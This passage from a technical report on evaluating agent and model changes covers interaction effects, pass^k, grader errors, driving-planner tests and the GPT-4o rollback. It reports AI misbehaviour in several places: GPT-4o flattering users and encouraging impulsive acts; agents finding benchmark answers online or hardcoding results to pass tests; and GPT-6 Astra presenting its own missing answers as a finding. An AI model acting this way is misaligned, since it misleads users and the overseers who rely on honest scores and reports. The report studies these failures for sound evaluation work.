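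- *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), on agents that review credit cases, requires a significant reduction in the error that the change was meant to fix. The change may also break no more than 0.5% of the cases that the old version got right.

The credit rule allows some broken cases because random variation would make a limit of zero impossible to meet. Even a limit of 0.5% would be too strict for the agent that Wu and Lim ran twice, since it lost six of its 88 successes on the second run without any change to the agent. A team should therefore run the old version twice and compare the results before choosing a limit.

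### When two things changed

A team often changes two things at once and then wants to know which one helped. Zhang and Chang split the combined effect into a rule effect and a response effect. For a critic, the rule determines when to raise an alarm, and the response is what the system does next.

Suppose the company installs a new detector and a new response together, and the share of completed requests rises from 60% to 74%. To explain the 14-point rise, it also has to test the new detector with the old response and the old detector with the new response.

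| | Old response: undo the last step | New response: explain the problem and list other tools |
|---|---|---|
| Old detector | 60% | 64% |
| New detector | 57% | 74% |

If the company changes the response first, the score rises by 4 points, and changing the detector then adds 10. If it changes the detector first, the score falls by 3 points, and changing the response then adds 17. The total gain is 14 points either way, but the detector's measured effect depends on the order. This could happen if the new detector raises more alarms, and the old response to an alarm undoes good work while the new one gives useful advice.

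This dependence is called an interaction. Its size here is the detector's effect with the new response minus its effect with the old one, or 10 − (−3) = 13 points. If it were zero, both orders would give the same split. Since it isn't, which figure to use depends on the decision being made. A company that will keep the new response gains 10 points from the detector, while one that can install only the detector loses 3. Estimating an interaction takes more data than estimating either effect, because the errors in all four scores add to its uncertainty.

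The split is not very informative if the old system had no detector. In that case, nothing triggers the response without the new detector, so the whole gain appears as a rule effect. To measure what the detector contributes, the company should compare it with a simpler way of triggering alarms, such as random alarms at the same rate.

Effects from different experiments can't fill in the table either. In the *Outcome Monitors* study of tools that fail silently, the complete monitor raised completion by 17.2 points and the list of other tools raised it by 11.4. The 5.8-point difference isn't the detector's effect, because the two experiments used different tasks and rules for when to warn.

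Ten changes can be combined in 1,024 ways, compared with eight for three changes, so a team with many changes can't test every combination. It can start by removing one change at a time from the full package. In the table, removing the new detector lowers the score by 10 points, and removing the new response lowers it by 17. These drops add up to 27 points, more than the total gain of 14, which is a sign of an interaction.

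The team needs to test the final combination in any case. *Sports Agent* (2026) describes a system that revises its own components and tests the combined result whenever it merges or removes several at once, because separate tests don't measure their combined effect. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in which several changes had each looked beneficial alone, but the company thinks that together they may have made the model flatter its users.

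### Frozen or retrained parts

Freezing the rest of the system isolates the effect of the new part. But a company that plans to retrain or adjust the downstream parts should test the adjusted system, as it would for a new retriever. Zhang and Chang recommend reporting the frozen and adjusted results separately.

The old version needs the same retraining as the new one. Suppose the old version scores 74% and the new one scores 78% after retraining. The upgrade seems to add four points, but if the old version would reach 79% with the same retraining, the upgrade lowers the score by one point. Freezing the rest of the system can lead to the opposite mistake, rejecting a part that only needs a small adjustment. The usual sign is many losses with the same cause, such as a language model that misreads the new part's format.

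### Average success or success every time

Average success doesn't show how reliably an agent completes any one task. The measure pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of *k* attempts at the same task, whereas pass@k, used earlier to compare checkpoints, needs only one success. If an agent succeeds on *c* of *m* runs of a task, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

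and the overall score is the average over tasks. For a task solved in eight of ten runs, average success is 80%, but pass^5 is 56/252, or 22%. One coding agent tested by Bjarnason and colleagues averaged 34.4% and had a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every task had had the same 34.4% chance of success, pass^5 would have been only 0.5%, so the agent must solve some tasks quite reliably.

The choice between average score and pass^5, the share of tasks solved in all five attempts, can reverse a ranking. *FAMA* (Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of running the same language model on airline customer service tasks. With Qwen3-32B, the standard method, ReAct, had a higher average than the paper's own method (30.4% against 26.8%) but a lower pass^5 (14% against 18%), though that pass^5 gap is only two of the 50 tasks. The contrast was clearer with Qwen3-4B, where ReAct and an older multi-agent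 method, IRMA, had similar averages (32% and 30%) but pass^5 scores of 26% and 12%.

Average success suits work that someone checks and can easily repeat, such as drafting an email, while pass^k suits actions that have to work every time, such as booking leave. A team that wrongly relies on the average may hear that the same request worked one day and failed the next. If it wrongly relies on pass^k, it may reject a version that solves more tasks on average, even though users could have retried the failed requests.

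### Replayed or live runs

In a replayed run, the new version responds to situations recorded from the old one. Replays need few resources and can't book real leave, and both versions face exactly the same situations. In a live run, or closed-loop test, the new version's actions change the situations it faces next. If the new selector picks a different tool, a live run shows what happens afterwards, while the recording contains only the result of the old choice.

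Replays are therefore most useful for a single decision or for the steps before the new version first departs from the recording. If it departs early in many tasks, the team needs live runs, though replays can still help narrow a list of candidates. Zhang and Chang cite a benchmark that ranked six ways of controlling an agent, once on slices of tasks and once on full tasks. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.74, but 2 of the 13 pairs with a clear order swapped places.

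### Language models as judges

A program can check whether the right day is booked, but it can't easily check whether a message to a manager is polite and complete. Teams often use a language model to grade results like the message because human graders are slow and expensive.

Random variation in the judge's scores may be a small problem. *AgentLens* (2026) tested a coding agent five times on the same 32 cases and found that 60.5% of the variation in the overall score came from whether the agent passed the automatic checks on its finished work. The agent passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

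Bias is more serious, because repeating the runs doesn't remove it. Suppose both versions answer 70% of questions correctly and the judge accepts every correct answer. If the judge also accepts 5% of the old version's wrong answers and 15% of the new version's, perhaps because the new version's are longer, the scores are 71.5% and 74.5%. The new version scores three points higher even though it is no more accurate.

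Grading programs can be biased too. Tank and Nama's spreadsheet grader couldn't calculate some correct formulas and marked them wrong, so a version that wrote more formulas would have looked worse. With either kind of judge, the people checking the changed outcomes should not know which version produced them. If they disagree with the judge more often about one version, the measured difference is unreliable.

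### Releasing in stages

A new version that passes these tests may still fail on requests that aren't in the test set. Before switching to it, the company can run both versions on each real request and show employees only the old version's answers. This roughly doubles the computing cost and can't show how they would react to the new answers. If the new version is an agent, its actions have to go to copies of the real systems.

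The company can then give the new version to a small share of users, a practice software engineers call canarying. Google's *Canarying Releases* lists three requirements: a way to send the change to part of the service, a way to judge whether the change is good or bad, and a release process that uses that judgement.

This stage is better at catching large failures than small losses. If the new version handles 50 requests in a week and completes 67% of them, the standard error of that rate is 6.6 percentage points. A harm that occurs in one request in 100 has a 39% chance of appearing at least once in those 50 requests, compared with 95% in 300.

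A small release also reveals only the problems the team measures. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI ran offline tests, safety checks and a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for flattery and launched anyway. Training had partly rewarded answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and the company's user trials rely on similar feedback, so they were poorly suited to detecting flattery. OpenAI has since said it will treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good.

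Overlapping releases make a fault harder to trace. In spring 2026, three changes to the coding tool Claude Code affected different groups of users at different times. Anthropic reports that the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, which its internal tests did not at first reproduce. One change, an instruction to write less, hurt coding when combined with other prompt changes, and the company reversed it after four days. According to InfoQ (2026), the tests had been too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. Anthropic now plans to test every system prompt change more broadly, release changes gradually, and allow time for problems to appear.

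The company also needs a quick way to return to the old version. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night it recognised the problem, but the full rollback took about another 24 hours. A team should keep the old part together with the prompts, search index and downstream models that worked with it, and decide in advance which results will make it switch back. It should also log every booking the new version of the leave-booking agent makes, because restoring the old software won't cancel the wrong ones.

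## What tests of whole systems have found

Tests of whole systems often disagree with narrower tests. Some of the clearest examples come from self-driving cars, where researchers can score the same software against a recording and in a simulator. But whole-system tests have also given wrong results, because a grader didn't run or checked too little, or because the score measured whether users approved of an answer instead of whether it helped them.

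### Driving in a recording and in a simulator

A self-driving car's planner plans the car's path over the next few seconds. An open-loop test gives the planner a recorded drive and measures how far its planned path is from the human driver's. The recorded car follows the human's path whatever the planner outputs. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car according to the plan, so a bad plan can lead to a situation that is not in the recording. The open-loop score is the planner's component score, and the closed-loop score is the system score.

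In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) compared planners' open-loop and closed-loop scores in nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. They used 1,118 scenarios of 15 seconds each. The open-loop score depends on errors in position and direction over the next eight seconds. The closed-loop score rewards progress, comfort, keeping to the speed limit and staying clear of collisions, and a scenario usually scores zero if the planner causes a crash. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

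The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) is a set of rules for following the car in front at a safe distance. Lowering its maximum acceleration from 1.0 to 0.1 metres per second squared raised its open-loop score from 38 to 48 but cut its closed-loop score from 77 to 54. With the lower limit, a car starting from rest reaches at most walking pace by the end of the scenario. The closed-loop score penalises a lack of progress, which probably explains much of the drop.

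A second reversal came from giving a learned planner more information. The researchers' own PDM-Open predicts the car's path with a small neural network. Adding the car's movements over the previous two seconds to the network's input raised the open-loop score from 69 to 72 but lowered the closed-loop score from 51 to 38. Adding the centreline of the planned route instead raised both scores, to 85 and 54.

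The table compares planners. In one version of the closed-loop test, the other cars follow their recorded paths, and in the second version they react to the car being tested.

| Planner | Type | Open-loop | Closed-loop, recorded traffic | Closed-loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| GC-PGP | learned | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| PlanCNN | learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
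| PDM-Open | learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| IDM | rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | both | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Replay of the human driver | recording | 100 | 94 | 80 |

For the first six planners, the correlation between the open-loop score and the closed-loop score in reacting traffic is −0.92. Dauner and colleagues illustrate the reason with one scenario. IDM chose a different lane from the human driver, so its open-loop score was low, but it stayed on the road. PDM-Open chose the human's lane and scored well against the recording. In the simulator, its small errors put the car slightly out of position, and its next predictions added to those errors until the car left the road. An open-loop test can't detect this buildup of errors because it puts the car back on the human's path at every step.

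PDM-Hybrid does well on both scores, but how it does so makes the open-loop score look even less useful. The simulator's steering software uses only the first two seconds of each eight-second plan. PDM-Hybrid takes those two seconds from PDM-Closed and lets a neural network adjust the rest. The adjustment raises the open-loop score by 42 points and leaves the closed-loop scores unchanged. With PDM-Hybrid included, the correlation weakens to −0.55.

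The closed-loop scores have faults too. *Towards learning-based planning*, the 2024 paper that describes the nuPlan benchmark, also found that learned planners did best in the open-loop test and IDM did best in the closed-loop ones. But the paper warns that the simulator's reacting cars follow rules similar to IDM's, which may give IDM an unfair advantage. This can't fully explain the result, because IDM also beat every learned planner when the other cars followed their recorded paths, though it beat PlanCNN by only three points.

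PDM-Closed has a different advantage, because it simulates 15 possible paths and picks the best using a formula that closely resembles the benchmark's own scoring. Some of its lead may therefore come from optimizing for the test. Its score of 92 in reacting traffic also doesn't mean that it drives better than the human driver, whose replayed path scored 80, because a replay can't brake when a simulated car does something that the real one didn't. All the planners also received perfect information about the road and the objects on it, which a real car doesn't have.

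Predictors, which estimate where other road users will go, have a similar problem. Researchers usually score them by the average distance between predicted and actual positions in a fixed set of recordings. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found a large disparity between this score and how well a car drives using the predictions. It attributes the disparity to a "dynamics gap". Predictions change how the car behaves, which changes how nearby drivers behave and therefore what the predictor has to predict next.

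For example, a predictor might wrongly predict that the car in the next lane will cut in. The self-driving car brakes and leaves a gap, and the other driver then uses it. In the recording there was no gap, so the same prediction would count as an error. The study also found that driving performance depends on a trade-off between the predictor's accuracy and its speed. If a predictor takes an extra fifth of a second, a car moving at 15 metres per second travels three metres further before the prediction is ready. The usual accuracy score leaves out this delay.

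### What more reasoning buys

Agent builders can often raise a model's reasoning effort, which lets it write out more reasoning before it acts. In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues tested whether this makes agents more successful by comparing a higher and a lower setting on complete tasks for four models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and o4-mini). The higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

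The paper's abstract describes this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which overstates the result because the 21 comparisons include ties. Even without ties, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 15 would occur about 40% of the time if each comparison were a coin toss. It is more accurate to say that higher effort produced no consistent gain. The result also isn't a reversal in this report's sense, since nobody measured a component score at each setting. For the Claude models, "high" meant a budget of 4,096 tokens, so the result may not apply to much longer reasoning.

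*An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) reports similar results from two agents given modelling tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. Higher effort led to more tokens and longer code, but performance improved on only some measures. Runs that cost more were not consistently better either. The clear exception was one task on which Claude Code's more expensive runs scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.71. A team can therefore test whether more reasoning effort helps on its own tasks, as it would test any new component.

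The leaderboard also shows why a team should test a model and its scaffold together. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold, while OpenAI models did better with SeeAct. A team that tested scaffolds with only one company's models could easily choose the wrong one for the other's. Costs varied even more than accuracy. One combination cost $171 and another $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

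Kapoor and colleagues found other problems by having a language model search the agents' logs. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a test of web research, an agent found the benchmark's answers online instead of doing the task. On two other benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. These shortcuts can raise the system score without making the agent more useful.

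The score also didn't measure how much harm a failure would do. Web benchmarks typically give zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. In the flight-booking tasks, agents sometimes paid with the wrong card. Two agents with the same accuracy could therefore pose very different risks to a company, and the company would have to read the logs to find out.

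Some failures came from the test rather than the agent. Agents on AssistantBench are told not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes gave no answer even after finding the right information, because it was unsure whether it was enough. In about 40% of failed tasks across three benchmarks, the agent had run into at least one problem in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. After paying for the runs, the researchers also discovered that the example conversations in one official agent for an airline benchmark included tasks from the test itself, so they dropped that agent's results.

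### Runs that nobody graded

The same leaderboard contained errors that its maintainers had missed. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, recalculated scores from the leaderboard's published files without running any agents. The most serious error affected TAU-bench Airline, in which agents change flight reservations for a simulated customer. Nine models had run under both a scaffold written for the benchmark and a general-purpose one. On the 41 tasks that involve the airline's database, accuracy was 13 points lower under the general-purpose scaffold, which suggested that general agents give up a lot of accuracy for their flexibility.

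The grader had checked only 51% of the general-purpose scaffold's runs and 98% of the other scaffold's. The grader runs when the agent hands the customer to a human or the simulated customer ends the conversation. The general-purpose agent often sent a closing message and stopped, and the simulated customer usually didn't reply with the signal that ends the conversation. The software then recorded the ungraded run as a failure.

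When Liu graded every run by the benchmark's own rule, the general-purpose scaffold's accuracy rose from 30% to 43% and the overall gap disappeared. That scaffold still trailed for seven of the nine models, but usually by only a few points.

Some of that rise does not reflect good work. Some tasks only require the agent to look something up, and the benchmark passes any run on these tasks that leaves the database unchanged, even if the agent did nothing useful. On tasks that require a change to the database, the general-purpose scaffold's score rose only from 28% to 33%. In each of the 23 runs behind this smaller rise, the agent had made the required change but had received no credit for it. The comparison is now fair in that the same lenient rule applies to both scaffolds.

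Liu's regrading covers only the airline tasks, so it doesn't change Kapoor and colleagues' results on two other benchmarks. On those, specialised scaffolds were more accurate than general-purpose ones in 20 of 24 comparisons.

The leaderboard's cost column had an error too. The logging software recorded some model calls twice, once for the call itself and once for the program around it, and counted both in the total. Of the 134 runs that Liu checked, the reported cost was exactly double the true cost in 70 and correct in 46. Because the error did not affect all runs equally, it made some agents look more expensive relative to others. Liu did not check the web-browsing runs listed at $171 and $1,577, but even if the larger figure is double the true cost, that cost is still more than four times the smaller figure.

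A third error added the grader's actions to the agents' logs. The grader carries out the correct actions itself to find the right final state of the database, and the software saved those actions in the agent's log. They appear in 68% of 2,334 airline logs. In 58 of these, the agent had called no tools, but its log shows every correct step. Anyone who used such a log to diagnose an agent, or to train another one, would be using some of the grader's actions as if they were the agent's.

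The maintainers reproduced all three errors and posted warnings on the leaderboard about five weeks after Liu reported them. As of early November 2026, they had not recalculated the published numbers.

Changing the grader can also change scores when the agent stays the same. Liu regraded old runs from a related benchmark, τ²-bench, using a newer version of its software. For four sets of telephone-support runs, the software misidentified the type of agent and rebuilt the simulated environment without some of the tools. Their scores fell by 59 to 82 points, and the software still printed a result without a warning. Even a correct change that the benchmark's developers had announced moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

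Liu therefore recommends publishing the share of runs that reached the grader and the exact version of the grader next to each score. The company with the leave-booking agent can do the same in its own tests. If a new tool selector makes the agent end conversations differently, an apparent drop in completed requests may only mean that more of them never reached the grader. The company should count the ungraded requests separately and grade them before it compares the two versions.

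### A correct reply after a wrong transaction

A grader can also run every time and still check too little. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 systems on 555 customer-service and sales tasks in simulated business software. Each task has its own list of checks, which can cover the agent's reply, its actions, their order, the final records and anything it must leave alone. The agent succeeds only if it passes every check.

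In one task, an agent processed a $15.50 purchase twice. Its reply was fine, and it had called the right tools in the right order. The only sign of a problem was the customer's loyalty balance, which was 310 points instead of 155. For four systems the researchers examined closely, grading only the reply would have overstated the success rate by 10.5 to 11 percentage points.

Checking only for forbidden actions would mislead a team in a similar way. On tasks with explicit prohibitions, agents avoided everything forbidden in 91.2% of runs but completed the task correctly in only 66.8%. So in about a quarter of the runs, the agent broke no prohibition but still failed the task. An agent that did nothing would pass every prohibition check, so a safety score needs a completion score beside it.

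An overall system score can also be a poor guide to how well an agent does a particular job. Muse Glimmer 30B came 12th of 16 systems overall but first on customer-support tasks, with 85 of 125 correct. A company choosing a support agent from the overall ranking would have overlooked it. That first place is uncertain because each task was run only once and the score has a standard error of about four points. Still, the company would learn more from rerunning a few good candidates on support tasks than from the overall ranking, in which the top eight systems are within three points of each other.

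### Benchmark leaders at real work

Benchmarks for agents mostly use tasks that a program can grade, but much office work can't be graded that way. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Each task has a list of requirements taken from the standards for human employees. A model's score is the share of requirements its work meets, and 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

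In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. They also scored similarly on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives their scores as 164 and 166.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) later tested six models, including the successors Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those two lead the index, but none of the six met the standard for employees. A company could use the index alone to decide which models to try first, but not to determine whether any of them could do the work unaided.

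Hong and colleagues at Epoch say that a manager would have rejected or sent back every one of these tasks, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that a model can take over 65% of the work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. A reader would have to notice that mistake before using any of the results, which could take more time than the model saves by meeting several easy requirements.

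The test set also changes as models improve. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and that step is now partly automated. Removing tasks that models can do keeps the test difficult, but a flat average over time could then hide progress.

In another test of professional work, reported in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 14 specialist suppliers, in fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it poor at software engineering, and described Fable 5.2 as smart but expensive. A software company that picked the overall winner would have got a model that is poor at its own kind of work. A company can use either test to decide which models to try, but it needs to test those models on its own work to choose one.

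### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, a new version of GPT-4o did well on most of its tests, but OpenAI had to withdraw it within days. OpenAI had combined several changes and had no release test for flattery. The company explained how the testing went wrong in an account published on 2 May 2025.

OpenAI had tried to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data through several changes, including the thumbs-up reward described earlier. Such feedback is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse.

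The new version then went through several kinds of test:

| Test | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness | Generally looked good |
| Trial with a small share of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt to use | Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off |

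The experts had not specifically reported flattery, and some were more concerned about changes in the model's tone and style. OpenAI's researchers had discussed the risk of flattery for some time and were studying related problems, such as users relying on the model emotionally, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few people's impressions, and it chose to launch.

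The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. The company began returning users to the earlier version on Monday.

OpenAI calls its explanation of the training an early assessment and gives no figures, so outsiders cannot check how much each change contributed. Its account of the testing is stronger evidence, because the company describes its own decisions and admits that the launch was "the wrong call".

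This failure differs from those in the previous sections because OpenAI tested the whole model with real users. The problem was that a thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer at the time, which is only a stand-in for whether it helped them. A post on the company's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

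The policy assistant could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the correct answer is the one the employee hopes for on 80 of 100 questions, and employees give a thumbs-up to 90% of answers they hoped for and 40% of answers they didn't. An assistant that always answers correctly gets 72 + 8 = 80 thumbs-up. A new version that wrongly gives the hoped-for answer to 10 of the other 20 questions gets 72 + 4 + 9 = 85, five more than before, with ten fewer correct answers.

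A larger trial would only make the company more confident in the wrong version. This is the same kind of failure as when a retriever's recall improves but the system's answers get worse, except that here the misleading measure is the score for the whole system.

People also want different things from the same system. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* points out that no single default personality could suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. An average approval score can rise because most users slightly prefer a warmer tone, even if the same change seriously harms a few people in distress.

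After the update, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let some users try new versions and comment before launch, and to publish known limitations with each update. Comments can reveal problems that a thumbs-up can't, but users who enjoy flattery may not report it.

The company with the policy assistant can check its stand-in more easily, because it can look up what happened after the assistant answered. It can take a sample of questions about leave and purchases, wait a few weeks, and see whether the requests that followed were approved. If an answer that employees liked led to a refused request, the company should count that answer as a failure.
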